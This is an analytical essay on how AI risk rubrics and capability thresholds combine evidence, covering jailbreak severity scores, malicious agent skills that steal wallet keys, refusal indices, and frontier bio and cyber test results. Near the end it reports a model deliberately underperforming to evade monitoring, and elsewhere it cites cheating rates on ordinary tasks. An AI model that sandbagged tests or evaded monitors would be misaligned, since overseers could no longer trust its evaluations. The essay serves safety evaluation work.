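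The special rule for capability gain fits this reading well. If a technique gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, the product is zero however many people know about it. Zero has no logarithm, so no number of points can represent it, and the scoring has to stop. A 0 on the other axes only means a low value, because a confidential technique may still leak and a technique that works on just one vulnerability can still be used against it.

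But the draft doesn't require equal steps. Two jailbreaks that both total 4 points get the same initial level. Suppose jailbreak A scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis. It produces expert-level output against a single vulnerability, is hard to use, and is known only to a trusted reporter. Jailbreak B scores 1 on every axis. Which has the higher expected harm, and by how much, depends on how much each point changes expected harm.

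| What one point multiplies harm by | Jailbreak A (4, 0, 0, 0) | Jailbreak B (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on every axis | 81 | 81 |
| 10 for capability gain, 2 for the others | 10,000 | 80 |
| 2 for capability gain, 10 for the others | 16 | 2,000 |

The tie is right if the steps are equal, but if they are unequal, either jailbreak could be 125 times as serious as the other. Anthropic seems to expect trouble with cases like A. The first reason it gives for raising a level by hand is an output severe enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

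The number of levels also limits how much harm each point can represent. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 16, and the levels divide that range evenly, so that each covers about four points. If a level is five times as serious as the one below, each point multiplies the harm by only about 1.5, and a whole axis multiplies it by five. Publishing a secret jailbreak would then make it only five times as serious, even though the number of people able to use it could easily grow a thousandfold. At 1.5 per point, a thousandfold increase would take 17 points, not 4. To be consistent, the designers would have to give some axes a much wider range than others, or accept that the difference in seriousness between levels is many times more than "several times" suggests.

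### Overlapping axes

A sum of logarithms gives the wrong score when assessors count the same fact on two axes. It doesn't matter if the axes merely tend to rise and fall together, just as the area of a field is its length times its width even if long fields are usually wide.

Anthropic takes some care to avoid counting the same factor twice. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. Discoverability covers the time before an attacker has the technique, and ease of weaponization the time after. Two overlaps remain. Capability gain is lower if many of a jailbreak's outputs are useless and an expert has to pick out the good ones. In the first version of the criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, a technique that needs many retries also scores low for ease of weaponization. Unreliable output could therefore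 lower a jailbreak's score twice. If a point is worth a factor of 3, the score would drop ninefold when it should drop threefold.

Breadth overlaps with capability gain too. Anthropic notes that when an attack has several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them, and capability gain surely includes the ability to complete a whole attack. An assessor can avoid counting this twice by grading each axis as if the others were fixed, much as Bayes' rule requires each likelihood ratio to account for the findings already counted.

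The axes omit some relevant facts. Resilient Cyber objects that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and a jailbreak of a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems are different risks, even if the technique is identical. The author expects most organisations to skip adjusting for this difference, as they did with CVSS.

### The cliff at zero, and the floor

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it in December 2021, so a jailbroken model that found it then would have provided a large gain. A jailbroken model that finds it today provides no gain, because every scanner detects it. Comparing the model with other available tools is right because the attacker's gain is what matters.

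However, the result is very sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1. Consider a jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective against many targets. If the other axes also run to 4, an assessor who gives it 1 for capability gain gets a total of 13 out of 16, while one who gives it 0 gets CJS-0. On a true product scale, the severity would fall gradually as the gain approached zero. The rubric has no grades between 0 and 1, so assessors who almost agree can end up several levels apart.

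The disagreement in June was about this axis. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations that led to the export controls. If so, the capability gain was at or near zero, and the scale would have rated the finding "informational", even though the government treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic may well have been right, but it wrote the axis, ran the comparison and had a large commercial interest in the result, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring.

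The rule that levels can only go up pushes the average level up. Suppose the formula puts a third of jailbreaks one level too high, a third at the correct level and a third one level too low. Even if reviewers spot every mistake, they can correct only the low ones, so the final levels are a third of a level too high on average. An assessor who wants to estimate severity should be as willing to lower a score as to raise it.

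The floor is easier to defend as a rule for action, because underrating a serious jailbreak probably does more harm than overrating a mild one. It also limits how far a developer can argue down the severity of a finding. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but contest the severity of findings. However, the floor doesn't stop a developer from giving low grades in the first place.

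In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own jailbreak rating, also in the style of CVSS. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the same test applies, that a point has to be worth the same factor on each axis.

### A thief that scores 3.3

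AI agents can install "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people have written. OpenClaw, an open platform for agents, hosts more than 60,000 of them. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in its marketplace, some of which stole passwords or cryptocurrency. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for vetting skills. In its first stage, a language model reads the whole skill and grades it from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions.

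| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | No free text affects what the skill does | Outside text goes straight into the agent's instructions |
| Data gravity | Public information | Private keys, payment details, passwords |
| Action irreversibility | Only reads | Deletes, publishes or pays |
| Blast radius | One user | Other platforms and third parties |
| Chain amplification | Little added danger from other skills | Much more dangerous in combination |

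The Skill Agentic Risk Score is a weighted sum of these grades divided by 2.7:

score = (w₁ × fidelity + w₂ × data + w₃ × irreversibility + w₄ × radius + w₅ × chain) / 2.7

The divisor gives a maximum of 10 if the weights add up to 9, since every grade is at most 3.

Suppose a skill copies its user's private key and empties the user's cryptocurrency wallet. The data is extremely sensitive and the payment is irreversible, so the skill gets 3 on both of those dimensions. It accepts no text from outside, harms one user at a time and needs no help from other skills, so it gets 0 on the rest. Its overall score is 3.3, which falls in the "benign" band.

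Giving more weight to data and irreversibility would not help, because an honest wallet app could get the same five grades as the thief. The app also holds a private key and makes irreversible payments, and nobody can hijack it through a prompt if no outside text can influence it. Any choice of weights would therefore give both the same score, even though "benign" is a reasonable rating for the app and a terrible one for the thief.

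The score leaves out whether the skill's author is malicious. For an honest skill, the expected harm is the chance that somebody hijacks it times the damage that would follow, so if that chance is zero, the expected harm is zero. A malicious skill does damage without being hijacked, so a zero chance of hijacking is irrelevant. The score is best read as a measure of exposure, meaning how much could go wrong and through which openings. It is weak evidence about whether this particular skill is an attack.

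Hossain and colleagues do test that hypothesis in a second stage. They run suspect skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records every action, and call a skill malicious only if the log contains a concrete trace of harm. A log showing that a skill stole a key would have a very large likelihood ratio, but a clean log is weaker evidence that a skill is safe, because some skills cause harm only in certain circumstances.

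But the second stage runs only on skills that were rated suspicious or malicious in the first stage and also flagged by an independent marketplace scanner. If a "benign" score decided the first verdict, the thief would never reach the sandbox. The scanner requirement adds to the problem. In the experiments, existing methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threats lay in plain-language instructions or in interactions between components. With that miss rate, at most 11% of such skills would reach the test most likely to expose them. This matters less for a benchmark of confirmed attacks than it would for a marketplace trying to find new ones.

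The study also reports data on tool use that would be a better basis for estimating a probability than the five grades. Most confirmed attacks involved a few powerful tools, such as those that run commands or write files. Tools that only read data were heavily used but were involved in almost no attacks. Someone who also counted how often harmless skills use the powerful tools could estimate a likelihood ratio for each tool.

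AURA, a 2025 framework for assessing the risks of AI agents, also averages scores but reports how concentrated the risk is. The thief's grades of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 average 1.2, as do grades of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. One common measure of concentration sums the squares of each dimension's share of the total. It gives 0.5 for the thief and 0.22 for the other skill, so a reviewer would know to examine the thief more closely. The reviewer would have to examine the honest wallet app just as closely, but that is a small drawback compared with passing both.

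### Multiplying safety by lack of capability

An open evaluation pipeline for the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, uses multiplication. The pipeline dates from September 2026. It combines a safety score S and a capability score C, both out of 100, in a weighted geometric mean:

score = S^w × (100 − C)^(1 − w)

With equal weights, the combined score is the square root of S × (100 − C), where S is the safety score and C is the capability score. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets √(90 × 40) = 60. A model with a safety score of 50 and a capability score of 28 also gets 60, because √(50 × 72) = 60.

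To see whether the tie makes sense, suppose S is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses and C is proportional to the damage an answer could do. The expected damage from one harmful request is then (100 − S) × C / 100. The last column of the table gives the expected damage if an attacker makes 20 independent tries and needs only one success.

| Safety | Capability | Score (higher is better) | Expected damage, 1 try | Expected damage, 20 tries |
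|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 53 |
| 50 | 28 | 60 | 14 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The weaker model is more than twice as dangerous when an attacker asks only once, because it answers half of all harmful requests. If the attacker keeps trying, the stronger model will eventually answer too, and it is almost twice as dangerous because its answer is more useful to the attacker. The two models are equally dangerous only for an attacker of some intermediate persistence, whom nobody has described.

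The bottom three rows show a more basic problem. A model that cannot do anything harmful gets 0, the worst possible score, if it never refuses. So does a model that always refuses, if it is capable enough, and so does a fully capable model with no safeguards.

People usually choose a geometric mean so that a high score for one quality can't make up for a zero in another. That makes sense when both qualities are necessary, as food and water are. But either perfect refusal or a complete lack of capability is enough to prevent misuse. The formula for that case is x + y − xy, where x is safety and y is lack of capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. MYCIN used the same formula to combine agreeing findings. It gives 0.94 for the stronger of the two tied models and 0.86 for the weaker. On a 100-point scale, these scores are 100 minus the models' one-try damages of 6 and 14.

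Capability should arguably count against a model even when its refusals are perfect, since safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model and remove them. But this is a reason to take off some points, not to give the model with perfect refusals the same score as the one with none.

### One average for refusing and answering

The newest of the four rubrics comes from a company that compares AI models for buyers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index draws on five evaluations, four of them adapted from public ones and one developed by the company to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects. The score is a mean of the two rates that gives more weight to refusals. As an ordinary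 weighted average, this is

index = w × R + (1 − w) × A, with w greater than 1/2

where R is the percentage of harmful requests refused and A the percentage of harmless requests answered. Artificial Analysis includes A because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top.

This is an index of value to a buyer, and unlike the geometric mean it has a form that decision analysis can justify. Suppose a fraction h of a company's requests are harmful, each harmful answer costs L, and each needless refusal costs K. The expected cost per request is

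h × (1 − R) × L + (1 − h) × (1 − A) × K

with R and A as fractions. The cost falls in a straight line as either rate rises, so ranking models by expected cost is the same as ranking them by a weighted average. The correct weight on refusals is

w = hL / [hL + (1 − h)K]

If w, the weight on refusing harmful requests, were 2/3, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86. A model that refuses 84% and answers 90% would also score 86, even though it answers 16 of every 100 harmful requests and the first model answers one. The equal scores are right for a company where one request in a thousand is harmful and a harmful answer is about 2,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. If a harmful answer is a million times as bad and the rate of harmful requests is the same, w should be 0.999, and the stricter model scores higher, 99 to 84. If only one request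 in a million is harmful and a harmful answer is 2,000 times as bad, w should be 0.002, and the more helpful model scores higher, 90 to 60.

Artificial Analysis says the index is meant to help people choose the most appropriate model for their use. A single published weight can do this only for people who would weight the two rates the same way. Others need both rates, from which they can quickly calculate their own average.

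The formula also gives every harmful answer the same weight. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which narrows the range of severity, but they still vary widely. Suppose 5% of the harmful requests concern biological weapons. A model that answers all of these and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 95%. So does a model that answers a random 5% of all harmful requests, but it gives out only a twentieth as many answers about biological weapons.

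Giving refusals more weight also rewards general strictness. If w is 2/3, a model that starts refusing nine percentage points more of both harmful and harmless requests gains three points without getting any better at telling them apart. Strictness varies a lot between models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that refusal strictness, truthfulness and "contextual harm" explained most of the differences between models, and that the benchmarks duplicated one another. Averaging duplicate benchmarks gives extra weight to whatever they measure, even if nobody intended it.

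The name of the index is broader than its content, which is limited to whether models refuse harmful requests. Artificial Analysis begins by citing recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still cause damage while carrying out an innocent one. The company leaves malicious tool use to a future version, along with areas such as bias and privacy, where the right response is debatable or depends on context. Its testing method does suit the narrower question of refusal. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without added safety filters, because those are the conditions a motivated attacker would find.

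Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its results separately. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and an 8.0% rate of cheating in runs on ordinary tasks. Each number is the rate of a specific event, but their average, 6.6%, is not the probability of any event. Readers can use the separate rates in calculations. If attempts were independent, for example, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have about an even chance of success within 12 attempts.

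### Marks for companies' policies

Two other ratings have similar names but grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' documents on how they manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts grade companies in several domains on the US school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

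These rubrics grade the quality of policies and practices. Adding points is less troubling here because the total doesn't need to be a probability, but the usual objections to weights and ordinal grades still apply. Averaging an A and an F gives 2.0, the same as two Cs, yet a company that neglects one domain completely may be more worrying than one that is mediocre in both. A lawmaker would also learn more about what a framework commits a company to from the 65 separate marks than from the total.

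The risk from a model depends on its capability as well as its developer's policies, so a company's grade shouldn't be treated as a risk level for its models. A company with excellent policies can build a very dangerous model, and may have written the policies because it expected to, while a model from a company with no policies may be too weak to hurt anyone. Good policies should lower the probability of harm from a model of given capability, but estimating by how much would require comparing how often harm occurs at companies with high and low grades.

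### Shared language, speed and repeatability

The designers use points mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic wants developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, which they couldn't do in June. A marketplace with 60,000 skills needs a quick way to sort them, and a language model can grade five dimensions far faster than an expert can write a report. An open pipeline also lets outsiders repeat a calculation and check that a developer hasn't adjusted the result.

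These benefits are real, but they don't depend on vague points. Anthropic could keep the jailbreak scale's four axes and its sum, and state that each point on any axis means, say, five times as many attackers, targets or dollars of damage. Assessors would add up the points just as quickly. They would disagree more openly about whether a technique reaches ten people or a thousand, but a common language is supposed to bring out that disagreement. A repeatable formula can't resolve it, because it only returns the same score for the same inputs, such as 3.3 for the thief.

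Resilient Cyber makes the strongest case for a common scale. It draws on experience with software security before CVSS, when inconsistent ratings wasted a great deal of effort. The author fears that every AI company and regulator will now invent its own scale, and would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, to maintain a shared one. OWASP is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8, and has connected it to SSVC's decision-tree method. That connection may matter more than the score because, as Gleave complains, companies decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a finding at all. Agreement that a jailbreak is "high" severity would change this only if the level came with a deadline, as the combinations of answers in CISA's table do.

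## From many capability tests to one risk level

To decide how dangerous a new model is, the largest AI developers describe a capability in words, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and run a batch of tests to find out whether the model has it, rather than adding up points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that most policies set capability thresholds and compare test results with them. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a yes-or-no question, so we can assign a probability to the answer and apply the rules for combining evidence directly.

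There are four common ways to combine many test results into one risk level. An "any" rule triggers the level if at least one result exceeds its cut-off, while an "all" rule requires every result to do so. A composite rule compares an average with a cut-off, and a holistic rule leaves experts to weigh the results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all leave the final decision to people, although the other rules appear within particular tests and thresholds.

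### Three out of four at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of concern, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level. An internal committee then reads the results and can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI publishes no formula for it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, which it released the following month.

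OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI used them to judge whether Astra had reached the High level, meaning that it could help a novice create a known biological threat. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Line | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
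| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above the threshold, and OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment, only two would be above it. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where the model refused or sidestepped 16 of the 60 questions. Excluding those questions gives 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, so the result on that test doesn't depend on the generous way of counting. OpenAI didn't state what it would have concluded if only one or two of the four scores had been above the threshold. It would quite possibly have concluded the same, since it wrote about keeping the High safeguards in place, and a new model is rarely weaker than the last.

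For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four other tests, in which the model predicts the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The reasoning is sound for threats that require a new design, because a model that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole task. But a model can also reach the Critical level by making a regulated biological agent from start to finish without human help. Regulated agents already exist, so low design scores are much weaker evidence that a model can't make one. OpenAI says it is working to cover additional risk pathways.

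Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) then announced that it did, based on benchmarks and expert assessments taken together.

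The most direct evidence came from tests in which experts supervised Astra without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, though the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, up from 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave no figure for the weight of Irregular's findings relative to the other evidence. Different set-ups may explain part of the conflict between the results, since OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

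### Alerts and arguments at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "alert thresholds" flag that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level, and staff then examine the model more closely. An alert may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. The framework's account of risk assessment gives no rule for weighing these inputs and acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis". ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks such documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

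If the closer look finds the model still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold. This is a reasonable way to correct an alert that triggers too early, provided someone keeps the old test scores, because moving the threshold doesn't make them weaker evidence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework update, calls it an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

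Anthropic commits to even less in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company relies on written arguments, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Anthropic gives one of its thresholds, for automated AI research, an explicit logical form. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1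 "may" cross the CB-1 threshold for weapons, also based on an overall view of mixed findings.

Outsiders can't tell from these policies how sure a company has to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In decision analysis terms, the company is using a low threshold probability without giving the number. In the running example, the hypothesis H, that a model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm, starts at 10%, and each test the model fails halves the odds. Ruling out H would take two independent failures if "ruled out" means below 5%, and seven if it means below 0.1%.

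### What happens as tests are added

Suppose that each test flags 90% of the models that have a capability (its sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't, and that the tests' results are independent given whether the model has the capability. With n tests, an "any" rule raises a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and an "all" rule detects a capable model with probability 0.9ⁿ. The table compares these two rules with one that requires at least half the tests to flag the model.

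| Tests | "Any": false alarms | "All": detections | "At least half": false alarms | "At least half": detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 19% | 66% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 0.006% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 64% | 12% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Adding tests produces more false alarms under an "any" rule and more missed capabilities under an "all" rule, however good the extra tests are. More testing should reduce mistakes, but both rules ignore most of the results. A flag from one of these tests has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a clean result has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. One flag and nine clean results therefore divide the odds that the model has the capability by about 35 million, yet the "any" rule still reports the capability. Nine flags and one clean result multiply the odds by about 21 billion, yet the "all" rule clears the model.

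Counting works better because these tests are equally informative, so the number of flags contains all the test evidence that Bayes' rule would use. The right number of flags to require depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Anthropic's test of whether a model can evade DNA screening uses an "all" rule. A model must succeed with all ten pathogens to reach even the lower level of concern. If a dangerous model had an independent 90% chance of succeeding with each pathogen, it would reach that level only 35% of the time. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one pathogen, so it would also have missed that level if the test had required five.

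An "any" rule becomes more cautious as more tests are run, whether or not the developer intends it. Developers who might prefer the rule for its caution can instead act at a low probability of H, and keep the same standard whether they run four tests or forty. They can also make each line harder to cross, but each test will then miss more of the capable models. With ten independent tests, holding the overall false-alarm rate at 5% means lowering each test's own rate to about 0.5%.

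Real tests also differ in how much evidence they provide. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, although passing them doesn't establish it. Suppose 98% of helpful models pass such a test, and so do 70% of unhelpful ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 and raises H from 10% to 13.5%, while a failure has a ratio of 1/15 and lowers it to 0.7%. Even three passes on independent tests like this would raise H only to 23%. So we can't tell whether "three out of four" is strong or weak evidence without knowing how often unhelpful models pass.

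### When "any" and "all" are the right words

A threshold can itself combine conditions with "or" or "and", as the Critical level for cybersecurity does. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes the general pattern, in which a threat usually has several routes, each requiring a set of capabilities at minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement of at least one route. If the worry is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own, a model that can only write deceptive e-mails doesn't qualify, but it might if it could also exploit software and move between machines.

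This describes the threat correctly, but it assumes the capability levels are known. If a route requires three skills and each test independently detects its skill 90% of the time, the tests will detect all three in a fully capable model only 73% of the time. With five skills, this falls to 59%. The logic of the threat defines H, but the evaluator still needs probability to work out how strongly imperfect tests support it.

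An "any" rule is also right where false alarms are almost impossible. In ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks that OpenAI used, a success counts only if the model retrieves a secret string from the target machine and a judge confirms that it exploited the intended flaw. One success in five attempts is therefore enough to show that the model can do it. This makes OpenAI's cybersecurity finding much firmer than its biology finding, because a high mark on a written exam has many more possible explanations than a working attack. But successful attacks on one browser and one operating system don't prove that a model can break into "many" such systems, which the threshold requires.

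### What an average leaves out

Irregular has published the clearest method for calculating a composite score. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. If a model succeeds 95%, 60%, 20% and 4% of the time at difficulties 1 to 4, and straight lines join the points, its level is about 3.6 with a preset rate of 10% and about 2.3 with a preset rate of 50%.

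Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one. The low rate makes sense if attackers can keep trying, since an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

A success rate estimates how capable a model is, not how strong the evidence is, because agreement between tests can't raise an average. A model that scores 70 on one test has the same average as a model that scores 70 on each of ten tests. If the results were added up as weights of evidence instead, each of the ten would add something to the total.

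Adding tests makes the average more precise, which is an advantage over the "any" and "all" rules. If a single test is typically off by 10 points, the average of 20 independent tests is typically off by about 2.2. The error shrinks this quickly only if the tests don't share the same errors. Running one task twenty times averages out the luck of a single attempt, but any quirk of that task affects all twenty runs. Readers can't tell from a composite score of 70 how precise it is, so the score needs a margin of error beside it.

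### Five findings, or one finding five times

In the running example, five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the probability of H from 10% to 96%. If the last four merely repeat the first, the probability should rise only to 25%, but an assessor who counts them separately would still get 96%.

Most batches of tests fall between these extremes, and a formula from survey statistics shows roughly where. Suppose n test scores have errors of the same variance v, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. An average of m independent scores has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

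m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent tests. As the number of tests grows, the equivalent number of independent tests approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

The same correction applies to weights of evidence, at least when the scores follow bell curves with the same spread and correlation whether or not H is true. The total weight is then the sum of the separate weights divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. In the table, the starting probability is 10% and each finding on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3.

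| Correlation of errors | Five tests are worth | Probability of H | Twenty tests are worth | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 96% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 70% | 4.2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 41% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five tests to twenty raises H by only six percentage points. Adding one equally strong finding with unrelated errors to the original five would raise H from 41% to 68%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore look for a test that would fail for different reasons than the existing ones, even if it is slow and expensive.

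The result for Astra's biology tests is just as sensitive to overlap. If each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each failure a ratio of 1/2, as in the running example, a score of three out of four raises the probability of H from 10% to 60% when all four results are independent, but only to 14% when the three passes count as only one piece of evidence. These ratios are invented, and OpenAI had reason to start from a higher prior.

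When tests overlap, the "any" rule raises fewer false alarms and the "all" rule misses fewer capable models. If ten tests are copies of one another, an "any" rule raises a false alarm 5% of the time, compared with 40% if the tests were independent, and an "all" rule detects 90% of capable models, compared with 35%. Adding more copies neither improves nor worsens the results under either rule.

### Benchmark correlations are not the r in the formula

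Scores on AI benchmarks often move together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the eight safety benchmarks they analysed duplicated one another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of 13 models, with separate experiments for each of five areas of risk, from cyber offence to self-replication. In the hacking challenges, a model's success correlated strongly with its general reasoning.

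Putting such a correlation into the formula as r would usually exaggerate the overlap. Two good tests of the same capability should agree, because capable models pass both and incapable ones fail both. For example, suppose two tests each have 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their results are independent given whether a model has the capability. If half the models have it, the results have a correlation of 0.72 across all models, even though no evidence is counted twice.

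The relevant r is the correlation between test results among models that are alike in the capability itself. Estimating it requires independent evidence of which models really help novices, such as laboratory trials, and this is the scarcest kind of evidence. When benchmarks correlate, an assessor has reason to look for overlap and then has to ask where it could come from.

### Where the overlap comes from

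Sometimes two tests share their questions. The virology problems in OpenAI's first test came from SecureBio, and the same system card gives SecureBio's own result on the Virology Capabilities Test, which appears to be the same exam. OpenAI reports 56% before adjustment, and SecureBio reports 58% after excluding refusals. The second figure confirms the scoring but adds little evidence about the model's ability in virology.

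The cybersecurity benchmarks share targets. ExploitBench and OpenAI's newer version of it both consist of flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 also supplies 181 of the 869 challenges in ExploitGym and some of those in another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. A model with unusual knowledge of V8 would score well on all four. Some of that knowledge may be memorized from published flaws. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

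The four High tests in biology have a less obvious link: they are all written exams, so a model could pass all four without being able to help any novice in the laboratory. Suppose one in ten models that can't help novices in the laboratory would still pass any written test. Then the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 however many written tests a model passes, and the probability of H can't rise from 10% to more than 53%. Raising it further takes a different kind of evidence, such as laboratory studies, which OpenAI says may ultimately change its conclusion.

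The tests also depend on the same elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools and surrounding software. If a team misses a technique that a determined attacker would find, every score is too low. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on capability. Refusals also lower scores across the tests, and correcting for them by counting refusals as correct answers raises all the scores together.

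Tests can also share errors that come from their experts or graders. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for three of its four Critical tests in biology. If those experts were too demanding, the reassuring results on all three tests share the same error. An automatic grader can also distort a whole benchmark. OpenAI built a better grader for SEC-bench Pro after finding that the public one couldn't reliably trace an attack to its root cause, which limited the scores models could reach.

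The most worrying source of shared error is a model that recognises tests. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded. In experiments that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This is not evidence that it hid its abilities in the biology tests, but the possibility limits what we can conclude from low scores. Ten independent tests with 90% sensitivity would all miss a capable model only once in ten billion cases. If one capable model in fifty held back on every test, all ten would miss at least 2% of capable models, and a hundred more tests of the same kind wouldn't lower that minimum.

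### Whether experts allow for overlap

Developers can reply that these problems are a reason to use holistic judgement. Unlike a formula that simply counts results, an expert can see that three agreeing tests measure much the same thing, and can give one working attack more weight than a dozen quizzes. OpenAI explicitly lets its committee consider how robust the methods behind each result are.

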